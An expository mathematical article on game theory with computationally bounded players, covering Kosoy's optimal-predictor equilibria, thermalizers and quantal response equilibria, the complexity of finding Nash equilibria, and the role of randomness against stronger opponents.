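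The players are uncertain because the table may be hard to compute from x, not because anyone withholds information. The input may be too long for a player to read in full. *Bounded Solomonoff induction using optimal predictor schemes* drops an earlier limit on the length of inputs and lets a program stop after reading only the beginning. The number of actions does not grow with k, so the results do not settle Christiano's question of how much computing power larger games need.

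Given predictors for everyone, player n acts in four steps:

1. It draws a budget j at random, as above, using its own function φₙ.
2. It draws its predictor's coin flips and, if the advice is random, the advice.
3. It forecasts the utility of each of its actions.
4. It picks an action with the highest forecast, choosing with equal probability among any that tie.

Averaging over these random choices gives a mixed strategy sₙ(x). The players draw separately, so their actions on any given input are independent.

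Player n's causal counterfactual takes an action a and lets the other players follow their strategies:

Cₙ(x, a) = the average of uₙ(x, a, b), with the other players' actions b drawn from their strategies at x.

Player n's predictor estimates this function. Computing it exactly would require running the other players' predictors at every budget they might draw, with every possible piece of advice and every sequence of coin flips.

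To judge the predictor, Kosoy draws x from the game's distribution and a uniformly at random from player n's actions. If the player has two actions, half of the questions put to the predictor concern each one, so errors about an action count even if the player never takes it.

The players' counterfactuals together form a reflective system. For any input, each counterfactual depends on only finitely many predictor programs, so the game has an optimal predictor system by Kosoy's general existence theorem.

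A strict maximizer's action can switch completely when two forecasts change places, so random advice can produce mixtures that a game may require but that breaking ties evenly cannot produce. In the version of Death in Damascus where Death is an ordinary player, he goes to Aleppo with probability 0.45 in the Nash equilibrium. If his forecasts for the two cities always tied and he broke ties evenly, he would go there half the time. Random advice can instead make the forecast for Aleppo slightly higher on 45% of draws and the forecast for Damascus slightly higher on the rest, much as it does for the bounded liar.

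The shared input can also coordinate the players, like a coin toss they both see. If two drivers see the same random string x, both can keep left when it begins with 0 and right when it begins with 1. They then play an ordinary Nash equilibrium on each input.

### A bounded equilibrium

Kosoy's main result for strict maximizers covers any distributional game with an optimal predictor system for its counterfactuals. For every player n, every ε between 0 and 1 and every rule A with the smaller budget that φₙ^(1−ε) allows,

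E[uₙ(x, s(x))] ≥ E[uₙ(x, A(x), s₋ₙ(x))] − O(φₙ(k)^(−c)).

All players follow their strategies on the left side, while on the right side player n follows A and the others keep their strategies, written s₋ₙ. Both sides average over inputs of size k and all random choices. The last term is an error of at most a constant times φₙ(k)^(−c), for some positive c. *Reflection with optimal predictors* introduces the error spaces behind this notation. The exponent c can be the smaller of ε and 1/2 for the predictor systems that the existence theorem provides.

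The proof follows almost directly from the theorem for one agent. Once the predictors are in place, player n's counterfactual is a fixed function of x and a, so player n is a single agent maximizing the forecasts of that function. Tie-breaking adds a small error, because a program that flips fair coins can only approximate a uniform choice among three tied actions.

As in a Nash equilibrium, only one player deviates, and the others do not react. The new rule may use any method within its budget, including reasoning about the other players' code. This budget is "somewhat smaller" than the player's own only on the doubly logarithmic scale. With k = 65,536, φ = 4 and ε = 1/2, the deviation may use time polynomial in 2²⁵⁶, while the player sometimes draws budgets near 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶.

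In Matching Pennies, let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. A player who tosses a fair coin wins half the time whatever the opponent does, and tossing a coin is within any player's budget. By Kosoy's theorem, each player must therefore get at least 0.5, up to the error. Their payoffs add up to 1, so both get about 0.5, even if one player has a far larger budget than the other.

### How bounded the players are

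The formula log log T(k, φ) = φ(k) · log log k defines "bounded" here. If φ were a constant n, the largest budget would be 2^((log k)ⁿ). Such functions, called quasi-polynomial, grow faster than polynomials but much more slowly than 2^k. But the guarantee improves only as φ grows, so the largest budget must eventually exceed every quasi-polynomial function.

The limit does not have to be exponential. It reaches 2^k only when φ(k) is at least log k / log log k, and φ may grow more slowly than that. Kosoy describes budgets beyond quasi-polynomial as still "far from exponential", since infinitely many classes of growth rates lie in between. The first class is the polynomials. Each later class contains the functions of the form 2^(f(log k)), where f is in the previous class, so the second class is the quasi-polynomials.

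If φ(k) is log log k, the largest budget is one level above the quasi-polynomials. In the table's example, k = 65,536 and the largest budget equals 2^k, enough to try every string of k bits. At k = 2²⁵⁶, φ(k) is 8 and the largest budget is 2 to the power 2⁶⁴, far below 2^k, which is 2 to the power 2²⁵⁶.

However, the guarantee improves very slowly. In the table's example with ε = 1/2, both φ^(−ε) and φ^(−1/2) are 1/2. If the unstated constant is 1, their sum is 1, so the player could lose all its utility without violating the bound. For φ^(−1/2) to fall to 0.1, φ must be 100. Keeping the largest budget below 2^k then requires k to be greater than about 2⁹⁹⁶. If φ(k) = log log k, reaching φ = 100 requires k to be 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰. The theorem describes what happens in the limit and gives no useful guarantee for games of practical size, although real predictors might do much better than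 the bound.

### Guessing a hidden bit

A player can get a much lower payoff in a bounded equilibrium than it would with unlimited computing power. Let x determine a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Player 1 can guess the bit, for a payoff of 1 if right and 0 if wrong, or pass, for a certain payoff of 0.6.

Suppose the bit is hidden from player 1, meaning no program within player 1's limits can guess it correctly noticeably more than half the time. The cryptographic bit from the previous section could serve, but only if the one-way function resists attacks with the very large budgets allowed here. A bit that takes quasi-polynomial time to compute would not stay hidden. *Predictor schemes with logarithmic advice* shows that if a quasi-polynomial program with suitably short advice almost always answers a question correctly, then there is a predictor whose average error vanishes.

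| Player 1's action | Actual utility | Optimal forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Guess 0 | 1 if the bit is 0, otherwise 0 | About 0.5 |
| Guess 1 | 1 if the bit is 1, otherwise 0 | About 0.5 |
| Pass | 0.6 | About 0.6 |

A strict maximizer almost always passes and gets about 0.6, but a player with enough time to compute the bit would guess correctly and get 1.

No bounded rule can do much better than passing, even one that guesses only on inputs that look promising. Suppose a rule guesses on a fraction g of the inputs. Because the bit is hidden, the rule guesses right on at most g/2 + γ of all inputs, where γ is negligible. Its average utility is therefore at most 0.5g + γ + 0.6(1 − g) = 0.6 − 0.1g + γ, a bound that decreases as g increases.

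A second player now joins the game and predicts whether player 1 will pass or guess, getting 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. If the bit is 1, the payoffs are as follows, with player 1's utility first.

| | Player 2 predicts a pass | Player 2 predicts a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 guesses 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Player 1 guesses 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Player 1 passes | 0.6, 1 | 0.6, 0 |

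In the only Nash equilibrium of this table, player 1 guesses 1 and player 2 predicts a guess. If the bit is 0, player 1's payoffs in the first two rows are swapped, and player 1 again guesses correctly in equilibrium. With bounded players, player 1 instead passes and player 2 predicts a pass, with payoffs of about 0.6 and 1.

Player 2's counterfactual for predicting a pass is the probability that player 1 passes, which is close to 1 on almost every input. An optimal predictor has to estimate this probability closely, which it can do without knowing the bit. Even a player 2 with enough computing power to find the bit should predict a pass, because its payoff depends on what player 1 will do, not on what player 1 would do with more time. If it assumed that player 1 was classically rational, it would predict a guess and almost always be wrong.

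The example also shows why the theorem covers only deviations with a smaller budget. Suppose computing the bit takes a budget of T(k, φ/2). Player 1 draws at least that much half the time, so it gets about 1 on those draws and 0.6 on the rest, an average of 0.8. A program that always used a budget of T(k, φ/2) would get 1. The theorem does not rule out this gain of 0.2, because φ/2 eventually exceeds φ^(1−ε) for every fixed ε. If a budget of T(k, √φ) were enough, player 1 would draw too small a budget with probability only φ^(−1/2), and its average utility would approach 1.

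### Comparison with an approximate Nash equilibrium

In an ordinary ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε from any change of strategy, including one that nobody could compute in time. (This ε measures utility and is unrelated to the one in the budgets.) In the hidden-bit game, player 1 could gain about 0.4 by always guessing correctly, so the bounded players' strategies form an ε-Nash equilibrium only if ε is at least about 0.4. This possible gain does not shrink as k grows, although the gain from bounded deviations vanishes.

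Matching Pennies can produce an even larger difference. Suppose player 2 can compute a hidden bit with almost any budget it draws, while player 1 cannot compute it with any of its own. If player 1 shows heads with probability one half, both sides are worth 0.5 to player 2. Player 2's forecasts may still contain a tiny error that favours heads when the bit is 1 and tails when it is 0. *Reflection with optimal predictors* states, without proof, a theorem that a predictor close enough to an optimal one is itself optimal if a somewhat larger error is permitted. Player 2's predictor can therefore have errors like this one.

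Player 2's choice then depends almost entirely on x, with very little real randomness. Player 1's optimal forecast for each side is still about 0.5, and if its predictor returns exactly 0.5 for both, player 1 breaks the tie evenly. Neither player can gain noticeably from a bounded deviation, but a player 1 with unlimited computing power could compute the bit and win almost every time. This is close to Shoham and Leyton-Brown's interpretation of a mixed strategy as the other players' expectations.

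Like an ordinary ε-equilibrium, the bounded equilibrium can allow an outcome that is much worse for both players than another available outcome. In Shoham and Leyton-Brown's game with payoffs of 1 and 500, up and left is an ε-equilibrium, although both players would do far better with down and right. If ε is 0.01 and we divide the payoffs by 500 so that they lie between 0 and 1, Player 1 would gain only 0.00001 by moving from up to down. Kosoy's bound eventually rules out up and left, because this gain stays the same while the permitted error shrinks as φ grows. But with an error of φ^(−1/2) and a constant of 1, that happens only once φ exceeds 10 billion.

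## Players who randomize towards better actions

A strict maximizer, which always takes an action with the highest forecast utility, can reverse its choice because of a tiny forecasting error. If it forecasts 0.500 for one action and 0.501 for another, lowering the second forecast by 0.002 changes what it does every time. Kosoy also studies a smoother kind of player, the thermalizer, which takes action a with probability

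2^(u(a)/T) / Z.

Here u(a) is the forecast utility of a, and Z is the sum of 2^(u(b)/T) over all actions b, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The positive number T is called the temperature, after a similar formula in physics that gives the probabilities of a system's states. The odds between two actions double each time the difference between their forecasts grows by T. At T = 0.1, an action is twice as likely as another if its forecast is 0.1 higher, and 1,024 times as likely if its forecast is 1 higher. A thermalizer chooses almost evenly among actions at very high temperatures and behaves almost like a strict maximizer at very low ones.

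Kosoy used such players because their smoothness removes the need for random advice, which the general existence theorem for optimal predictor systems requires. Kosoy had earlier proposed them as a way to eliminate some of the Nash equilibria that arise when players can read each other's programs.

### Free utility

A thermalizer's mixed strategy maximizes free utility, which is expected utility plus T times the strategy's entropy. The entropy of a strategy s is

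H(s) = −Σ s(a) · log s(a),

with logarithms in base 2. It measures how random the strategy is, from 0 for a pure strategy to log n for an even choice among n actions.

To see why, let θ be the thermalizer's strategy and ρ any other. Their relative entropy, D(ρ‖θ), is the sum of ρ(a) · log(ρ(a)/θ(a)) over all actions. It is never negative, and it is 0 only if the two strategies are the same. By the definition of θ, log θ(a) = u(a)/T − log Z. Substituting this gives

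D(ρ‖θ) = log Z − H(ρ) − E_ρ[u]/T,

where E_ρ[u] is the expected utility of ρ. Multiplying by T and rearranging gives

E_ρ[u] + T · H(ρ) = T · log Z − T · D(ρ‖θ).

The left side is the free utility of ρ. The thermalizer's strategy has a free utility of T · log Z, and any other strategy's free utility is lower by exactly T times its relative entropy to the thermalizer's strategy.

Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and T = 1. Their weights are then 2 and 1, so the thermalizer takes the better action with probability 2/3.

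| Strategy | Expected utility | Entropy | Free utility | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better action with probability 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.918 | 1.585 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.085 |
| Better action always | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.585 |

The highest free utility is log 3, or about 1.585. The thermalizer gives up a third of a unit of expected utility to reach it. With n actions, it gives up at most T · log n, because entropy lies between 0 and log n. For ten actions at T = 0.01, this bound is about 0.033.

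### Thermalizers with bounded predictors

Kosoy first proves a theorem about a single agent M that thermalizes the forecasts of optimal predictors. For any other rule A within the same limits on time and advice,

E[u(x, M(x)) + T · H(M(x))] ≥ E[u(x, A(x)) + T · H(A(x))] − δ(k, j).

H(M(x)) is the entropy of the agent's choice on input x, counting all the randomness in its coin flips and advice. The error δ is the fourth root of an error the error space allows, whereas for strict maximizers it was the square root. An allowed error of 0.0001 therefore gives a δ of 0.1 instead of 0.01.

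The weaker bound comes from an extra step in the proof. The agent's forecasts vary slightly with its coins and advice, so its strategy is a mixture of slightly different thermal distributions. Two runs of an optimal predictor nearly agree, so this mixture must be close to the thermal distribution for the average forecast. Kosoy bounds the relative entropy between the two by the typical difference between forecasts, not by its square, and this adds a second square root. The free-utility identity then shows that no rival has a noticeably higher free utility when we judge actions by their forecasts. As in the proof for strict maximizers, we can use orthogonality to replace the forecasts with the actual utilities.

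The theorem about games follows in much the same way as before. Each player n has a temperature Tₙ, which may depend on the problem size k, and draws its computing budget at random. If the players' causal counterfactuals have an optimal predictor system, then for every ε between 0 and 1 and every rule A with the smaller budget that φₙ^(1−ε) allows,

E[uₙ(x, s(x)) + Tₙ · H(sₙ(x))] ≥ E[uₙ(x, A(x), s₋ₙ(x)) + Tₙ · H(A(x))] − O(φₙ(k)^(−c)).

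No player can noticeably raise its own free utility by a bounded deviation. For the predictor systems that the existence theorem provides, the exponent c can be the smaller of ε and 1/4. Convergence is even slower than for strict maximizers, since φ^(−1/4) falls to 0.1 only when φ reaches 10,000.

This result also means that deviating can raise a player's ordinary expected utility by at most Tₙ times the logarithm of the player's number of actions, plus the same error. If the temperatures fall to 0 as k grows, the thermalizers reach a bounded Nash equilibrium like that of strict maximizers.

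### Why fixed advice is enough

Fixed advice is enough for a reflective system that satisfies the Hölder condition, but strict maximizers violate that condition. If the forecasts for the first and second actions are 0.500 and 0.501 and then swap, a strict maximizer's probability of taking the first action jumps from 0 to 1. For a thermalizer at T = 0.1, it rises only from 0.498 to 0.502. At T = 0.001 it rises from 1/3 to 2/3, so whether the condition holds also depends on the temperature.

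Kosoy proves the condition by tracing how a change in player 2's forecasts affects player 1's counterfactual. The relative entropy between player 2's old and new strategies is at most the sum of the absolute changes in its forecasts, divided by T. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result of information theory, then implies that no event's probability changes by more than the square root of half the relative entropy. Because payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the same bound applies to changes in player 1's expected utilities.

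The factor of 1/T grows as the temperature falls, and the proof requires it to grow no faster than a constant times φ(k)^(1/4−ε), for some positive ε. A constant temperature satisfies this, and so does T = φ(k)^(−1/5), which falls to 0. All players must also use the same φ, so that they draw their budgets from the same range. If player 2's range were much smaller, switching player 2 to fixed advice could change its forecasts by more than player 1's error bound allows.

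Strict maximizers relied on random advice to mix actions in uneven proportions, but a thermalizer can do so by randomizing its own choices. At T = 0.1, a steady difference of 0.029 between two forecasts makes it take the worse action 45% of the time.

### Quantal response equilibrium

Economists had described the same kind of equilibrium two decades earlier. In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) assumed that players choose according to relative expected utility, with some error, and expect the others to do the same. A quantal response equilibrium is a fixed point where the players' expectations match how they all choose. In *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) describe the most common version, the logit equilibrium, in which an action's probability is proportional to e^(λu). The precision λ corresponds to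 (ln 2)/T, so a temperature of 0.1 is a precision of about 6.9.

Thermalizers with exact forecasts therefore play a logit equilibrium on every input, but bounded thermalizers may not. In the hidden-bit game, for example, player 1 forecasts about 0.6 for passing and about 0.5 for each guess. At T = 0.1, it passes about half the time and makes each guess a quarter of the time. With exact forecasts, it would guess correctly 94% of the time.

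The temperature's effect is less obvious when each player's incentives depend on the other's strategy, as in an asymmetric Matching Pennies game where player 1 prefers matching on heads to matching on tails.

| | Player 2 shows heads | Player 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 shows heads | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Player 1 shows tails | 0, 1 | 0.25, 0 |

Let p and q be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 show heads. Heads is better than tails by q − 0.25(1 − q) = 1.25q − 0.25 for player 1, and by (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p for player 2. In a thermalizers' equilibrium,

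p / (1 − p) = 2^((1.25q − 0.25)/T) and q / (1 − q) = 2^((1 − 2p)/T).

These equations have the following solutions.

| Temperature | p (player 1 shows heads) | q (player 2 shows heads) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Limit as T approaches 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The last row is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Player 1 shows heads half the time, as in the symmetric game, because p has to make player 2 indifferent between heads and tails, and player 2's payoffs have not changed. Player 1's larger prize for matching on heads affects only player 2's strategy in this equilibrium, but at positive temperatures it also makes player 1 more likely to show heads.

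People behave more like the thermalizers in this respect. Goeree and colleagues report that players in laboratory versions of such games choose the side with the larger prize more than half the time. Their main example pays 10 for one match and 2 for the other. As the temperature falls, its logit equilibria follow the same path, with Player 1's probability starting at one half, rising, and returning to one half.

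Noise can leave both players better off. In the game above, their average payoffs are 0.2 and 0.5 in the Nash equilibrium and about 0.22 and 0.54 at T = 0.1. At that temperature, player 1 could still gain another 0.02 by always showing heads, and player 2 another 0.04 by always showing tails.

### Whether entropy is a preference

A player that maximizes free utility acts as if it valued randomness for its own sake, but the same choices have other explanations. Goeree and colleagues attribute the randomness in quantal response to bounded rationality or to influences on a player's payoffs that other people cannot observe. In the second case, each player adds a private random disturbance to the expected payoff of every action and picks the action with the highest total. If the disturbances are independent and follow the extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly logit.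 The player always maximizes its own payoff, but the other players know only the probability distribution of that payoff.

Alternatively, players may randomize because precise control takes effort. *Empirical equilibrium* (Velez and Brown, 2018) discusses control-cost games, which build on this idea. Suppose the effort of playing a strategy s reduces utility by T · (log n − H(s)), which is zero for an even choice among the n actions and T · log n for a pure strategy. Expected utility minus this penalty differs from free utility only by a constant, so the best strategy is again the thermalizer's.

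We can also take free utility literally, as a description of what an agent wants. *Trembling hand perfection for mixed quantal/best response equilibria* reformulates quantal responses as best responses under objectives more general than expected utility. However, wanting free utility has strange consequences. At T = 1, a choice between actions worth 1 and 0 has a free utility of 1.585, so a player with this preference would refuse a certain payoff of 1.5 to keep the choice, even though neither action is worth more than 1. Listing the worse action twice under different names raises free utility to 2, while expected utility falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

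A thermalizer also does not follow CDT with its original utility function. The expected utility of a mixed strategy is an average, so it can never exceed that of the best action in the mixture, but free utility can. It seems more reasonable to regard the entropy term as a drawback of the model. At a low temperature this drawback is small, and the term makes the players' strategies respond smoothly to their forecasts.

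### Which Nash equilibria survive

Kosoy defines a thermodynamic equilibrium as a set of strategies in which every player thermalizes its expected utilities given the others' strategies. A zero-temperature equilibrium is a limit of these equilibria as the temperatures fall to 0. Every finite game has at least one zero-temperature equilibrium, and all of them are Nash equilibria, because the most any player could gain by changing strategy, T · log n, falls to 0 with the temperature. McKelvey and Palfrey had already proved that logit equilibria approach a subset of the Nash equilibria.

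Bad equilibria can survive when players randomize towards better actions. In the drivers' game, all three equilibria survive at low temperatures. Random driving is an equilibrium at every temperature, because it makes both sides look equally good. Below a temperature of about 0.35, there are two more equilibria, which approach both drivers keeping left and both keeping right as the temperature falls.

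To select a single equilibrium, McKelvey and Palfrey instead start at a high temperature, where there is only one logit equilibrium, and follow it as the temperature falls. In all but exceptional games, this path leads to a unique Nash equilibrium. Suppose each driver gets 1 if both keep left and 0.5 if both keep right. Left is then the better choice against a driver who chooses at random, so the probability of keeping left starts slightly above one half and rises until both drivers keep left. If the two payoffs are equal, the game is one of the exceptional cases, and the probability stays at one half.

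The path can also lead to the worse equilibrium. In a game from Goeree and colleagues, two players each choose one or two units of effort, and each receives the lower of the two numbers minus the cost of their own effort. If each unit costs 0.6, they get 0.8 each when both choose two units and 0.4 each when both choose one. But against an opponent who chooses at random, two units earn 0.3 on average and one unit earns 0.4, so the path leads to low effort. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* determines which equilibrium the path selects in two-player, two-action coordination games.

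Kosoy also claimed, incorrectly, that every zero-temperature equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect, meaning that it survives at least some small probability of mistakes. Velez and Brown note that earlier work found limits of logit equilibria that put weight on weakly dominated actions, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. One of their own games shows how this happens.

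| | Player 2 chooses b₁ | Player 2 chooses b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses a₁ | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Player 1 chooses a₂ | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

Player 2 always does better with b₁. If there is any chance of b₂, player 1 does better with a₁, so trembling-hand perfection requires a₁. A thermalizer's choice, though, depends on how large this advantage is compared with T. At T = 0.1, player 2 chooses b₂ about once in a million times, and a₁ is better than a₂ by only about 0.000002, so player 1 chooses almost evenly. As T falls, the advantage shrinks much faster than T, so in the only zero-temperature equilibrium player 1 chooses the dominated action, a₂, with probability one half.

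A similar game refutes Kosoy's conjecture that zero-temperature equilibria are subgame perfect, which means that the strategies remain an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points the players never reach. Player 2 moves first and either stops, which gives both players 2, or continues. If player 2 continues, player 1 chooses between an outcome that gives player 1 2 and player 2 1, and an outcome that gives both 0. Player 1 should choose the first. But thermalizers who choose complete plans before play hardly ever reach player 1's turn, so player 1 is again almost indifferent and plans the bad choice half the time. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998) avoids this by applying quantal response separately to each decision point, so that player 1 compares 2 with 0. According to Goeree and colleagues, the limits of this version are sequential equilibria,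 which are always subgame perfect.

The thermalizer's even treatment of near-ties helps with the problem that led Kosoy to propose these equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each player submits a program that reads the other's program before choosing. Two programs that always defect form a Nash equilibrium. Now suppose another program does exactly as well as the one that always defects when facing an unconditional defector, and at least as well when facing any other program. A thermalizer must submit this program at least as often as the one that always defects, so it submits the latter with probability at most one half. The pair of unconditional defectors is therefore not a zero-temperature equilibrium. Kosoy believed that this pair was still trembling-hand perfect,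 because the mistakes in that test can be chosen to favour the defectors.

Velez and Brown propose a less restrictive test, called empirical equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium passes if it is the limit of behavior in which players choose one action more often than another only if the first has a higher expected utility. Some equilibria that pass are not limits of logit equilibria.

Players who adjust to one another may be unable to follow an equilibrium all the way to zero temperature. Suppose both players in the asymmetric Matching Pennies repeatedly replace their strategies with thermalized responses to each other's latest strategy. At T = 0.3, small departures from the equilibrium die out, but at T = 0.1 they grow. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) defines a barrier to learning as the highest precision up to which such responses remain stable, and treats the equilibrium at that precision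 as the limit of what players can learn.

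## What bounded predictors cannot compute

Kosoy's theorems show that suitable predictors exist for players with limited computing power, and how well players do with these predictors. They do not establish how hard it is to find an equilibrium or a predictor. They also assume that each player's computing limit is fixed in advance and that computation within that limit does not reduce the player's payoff.

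### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, but his proof gives no fast way to find one. Computer scientists compare the difficulty of finding one with that of solving a puzzle called End of a Line. In the puzzle, a huge number of points form separate lines. Each point has an n-bit name, and a short program lists the points before and after it, if there are any. Given a point where one line begins, the task is to find another point where a line begins or ends. Such a point must exist because the line has to stop somewhere. We can follow the line to its end, but with 100-bit names this may take up to 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

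The class PPAD contains every search problem that we can quickly translate into this puzzle. A problem in the class is PPAD-complete if we can also quickly translate the puzzle into it. A fast algorithm for one PPAD-complete problem would therefore give fast algorithms for the whole class. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and Chen and Deng proved that this holds even with two players. *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023) notes that researchers widely believe PPAD-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithms, although nobody has proved it.

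Accepting an approximate equilibrium helps only if the permitted error ε is not too small. Chen, Deng and Teng show in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) that no algorithm can find an ε-equilibrium in time polynomial in both 1/ε and the number of actions each player has, unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm.

For a fixed error such as 0.1, Lipton, Markakis and Mehta found a simple method that is faster than exponential. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Take any Nash equilibrium, draw s actions at random from each player's mixed strategy, and replace each strategy with the frequencies in its sample. Call the samples good if this changes each action's expected payoff by at most ε/2. A player's sample contains only actions that were best responses in the equilibrium, so with good samples the player can gain at most ε by switching.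 A standard bound on sampling errors implies that good samples exist whenever s > 2 ln(4n)/ε².

We can use this fact without knowing the equilibrium by trying every pair of samples of size s and checking whether the resulting strategies form an ε-equilibrium. At least one pair must pass. There are at most n²ˢ pairs, so the running time is n to the power O(log n/ε²). For ε = 0.1, the numbers are as follows.

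| Actions per player | Sample size s | Pairs of strategies to check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 416 | 173,889 |
| 3 | 497 | About 1.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | 738 | About 4 × 10⁴⁰ |

With ε fixed, the running time is quasi-polynomial in n. At n = 1,024, n^(log n) is 2¹⁰⁰, compared with 2³⁰ for n³ and 2¹⁰²⁴ for 2ⁿ.

We probably cannot do much better. Rubinstein's *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016) assumes the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, the hypothesis that End of a Line takes roughly exponential time. Under this assumption, it proves that for some constant ε, finding an ε-equilibrium of a two-player game takes time n^(log^(1−o(1)) n), where o(1) vanishes as n grows. The assumption is stronger than the belief that PPAD-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithms. The lectures *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) call the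 quasi-polynomial algorithm essentially optimal if the hypothesis holds.

The earlier paper *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (2015) shows where a quasi-polynomial bound comes from. Its construction starts with a game between two groups of m small players, each with two actions, and puts one large player in charge of each group. The large player picks a block of √m small players and an action for each of them, so it has about N = 2^√m actions. Then m is about (log N)², so if the original game takes about 2ᵐ steps to solve, the new one takes about N^(log N). The paper's lower bound rested on an unproved conjecture about a related circuit problem.

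Selecting a particular kind of equilibrium can be even harder. According to the survey, deciding whether a two-player game has an equilibrium that assigns positive probability to a given action is NP-hard.

### Christiano's question about large games

In the comments under *Implementing CDT with optimal predictor systems*, Christiano asked what very rational players should do in games whose equilibria nobody can find quickly. He expected Kosoy's players to need computing resources exponential in the size of the game before they approached a Nash equilibrium. Kosoy replied that the theorem keeps the number of actions constant, and that the difficulty lies in computing the payoffs from the input. Kosoy added that the resources needed would in any case grow less than exponentially with the size of the game, because of the algorithm of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta.

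Kosoy is right about the theorem. If two players have two actions each and we know the payoffs, we can find a 0.1-equilibrium by checking fewer than 174,000 pairs of strategies, however large the problem size k is. The PPAD results don't rule this out because they concern games with a growing number of actions or players. But a bounded predictor may still be unable to compute the payoffs, as in the hidden-bit game.

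Christiano's estimate was too high for two-player games with a fixed error, where quasi-polynomial time is enough. It is closer to what anyone can achieve for exact equilibria, because the classic Lemke–Howson algorithm takes exponential time. Rubinstein notes that finding an equilibrium with a fixed error is PPAD-complete when the number of players grows.

Kosoy's reply does not answer Christiano's original question, though, because the theorem doesn't cover games whose sets of actions grow. The proof sums one forecasting error per action, so its guarantee weakens as the number of actions rises. In a two-player game, the players would probably still have enough time for the search, since their budgets eventually exceed every quasi-polynomial function.

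### The search for advice

In Kosoy's theorem, a player receives its advice without having to compute it. The construction for a single prediction problem shows how much computation that advice can require. At k = 40 and j = 65,536, there are 131,071 candidate programs, and each may run for 65,536 steps on each of about 10¹² inputs. Running them all takes up to about 10²² steps and produces at most 16 bits of advice, which apply only to that k and j.

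None of this work counts against the player's budget. A player that draws its budget at random also needs advice for whichever level it draws. In the earlier example with k = 65,536, there are about 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible levels, and the definition allows different advice at each of them. Nobody could store a table that large, but the theorem assumes the player has the right entry for the level it draws.

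The search for advice is harder when players predict one another, because the best advice for one predictor depends on the advice the others have. In the existence proof, each predictor at level j chooses among j advice strings and may give positive probability only to those with the smallest error, given what all the predictors do. This is the same kind of condition as a Nash equilibrium, with predictors as players and advice strings as actions. The number of strings grows with j, even though the number of actions in the original game does not. Finding advice may therefore be hard in the same way that finding equilibria of large games is hard.

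The players' advice must also come from the same optimal predictor system, just as players with reflective oracles must share one oracle. Otherwise, two drivers could each wrongly predict what the other will do and crash.

Kosoy's uniform predictors need no advice because they test programs on random examples. In the case above, 65,536 examples would reduce the work from about 10²² steps to about 6 × 10¹⁴. But the method needs a source of questions with known answers. In a game, the answers depend on what the other players' predictors forecast, so the player would first have to know those predictors or observe them running.

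The analysis does not count the work of finding the players' advice, but the comparison with rival rules is fair because the rivals may use advice on the same terms.

### Opponents with more computing power

A deterministic forecaster always loses to an opponent that can run it. Suppose a forecaster takes t steps to predict which side player 2 will show in Matching Pennies. If player 2 has the forecaster's code and slightly more than t steps, it can run the code and show the side the forecaster didn't predict. More time helps the forecaster only until player 2 gets more time as well.

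The same argument limits the accuracy of probabilistic forecasts. Let r be the forecast probability of heads, and suppose player 2 shows heads when r is at most one half and tails when it is higher. The squared error is (1 − r)² in the first case and r² in the second. It is at least 1/4 in both cases, so no deterministic forecaster can do better against this opponent than one that always forecasts one half.

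Tossing a fair coin in private removes the opponent's advantage in this game, even if the opponent has the player's source code and unlimited computing power. In Kosoy's reflective systems, a computation that reads a predictor's code has no access to the results of the predictor's coin tosses. Random advice protects the player in the same way, because an opponent that runs the predictor has to draw its own advice.

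A program that uses a private coin to choose its moves can keep an opponent from predicting each move, but the opponent may still work out the odds. If the program plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent that knows these odds can always play paper, winning half the rounds and losing a quarter on average.

The randomness must also be real, or at least look real to the opponent. Suppose player 1 has only 20 random bits for 1,000 rounds of Matching Pennies and uses a known program to stretch them into 1,000 choices. An opponent with enough time can list all 1,048,576 possible starting strings, keep those that fit the play so far, and predict the choice that most of them produce next. Every wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the list, so the opponent is wrong at most 20 times and wins at least 980 rounds. With 256 random bits, the list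 is far too long to search, and a good pseudorandom generator makes the choices look random to any opponent with a realistic amount of computing power.

*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) studies repeated zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and assumes that the equilibrium of a single round requires randomizing. Against an opponent with unlimited computing power, a player in an n-round equilibrium needs a number of random bits proportional to n. Against polynomial-time opponents, a few random bits are enough if one-way functions exist. If one-way functions do not exist, a fast program can exploit any player that uses too few bits, although the proof guarantees only a small advantage.

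How much randomness the players need depends on the conflict between them. Hubáček and colleagues show that if each player has some equilibrium that gives it more than the lowest payoff the others could hold it to, the repeated game has an equilibrium in which the number of random bits doesn't grow with the number of rounds. The players can then sustain a plan by threatening to punish anyone who departs from it.

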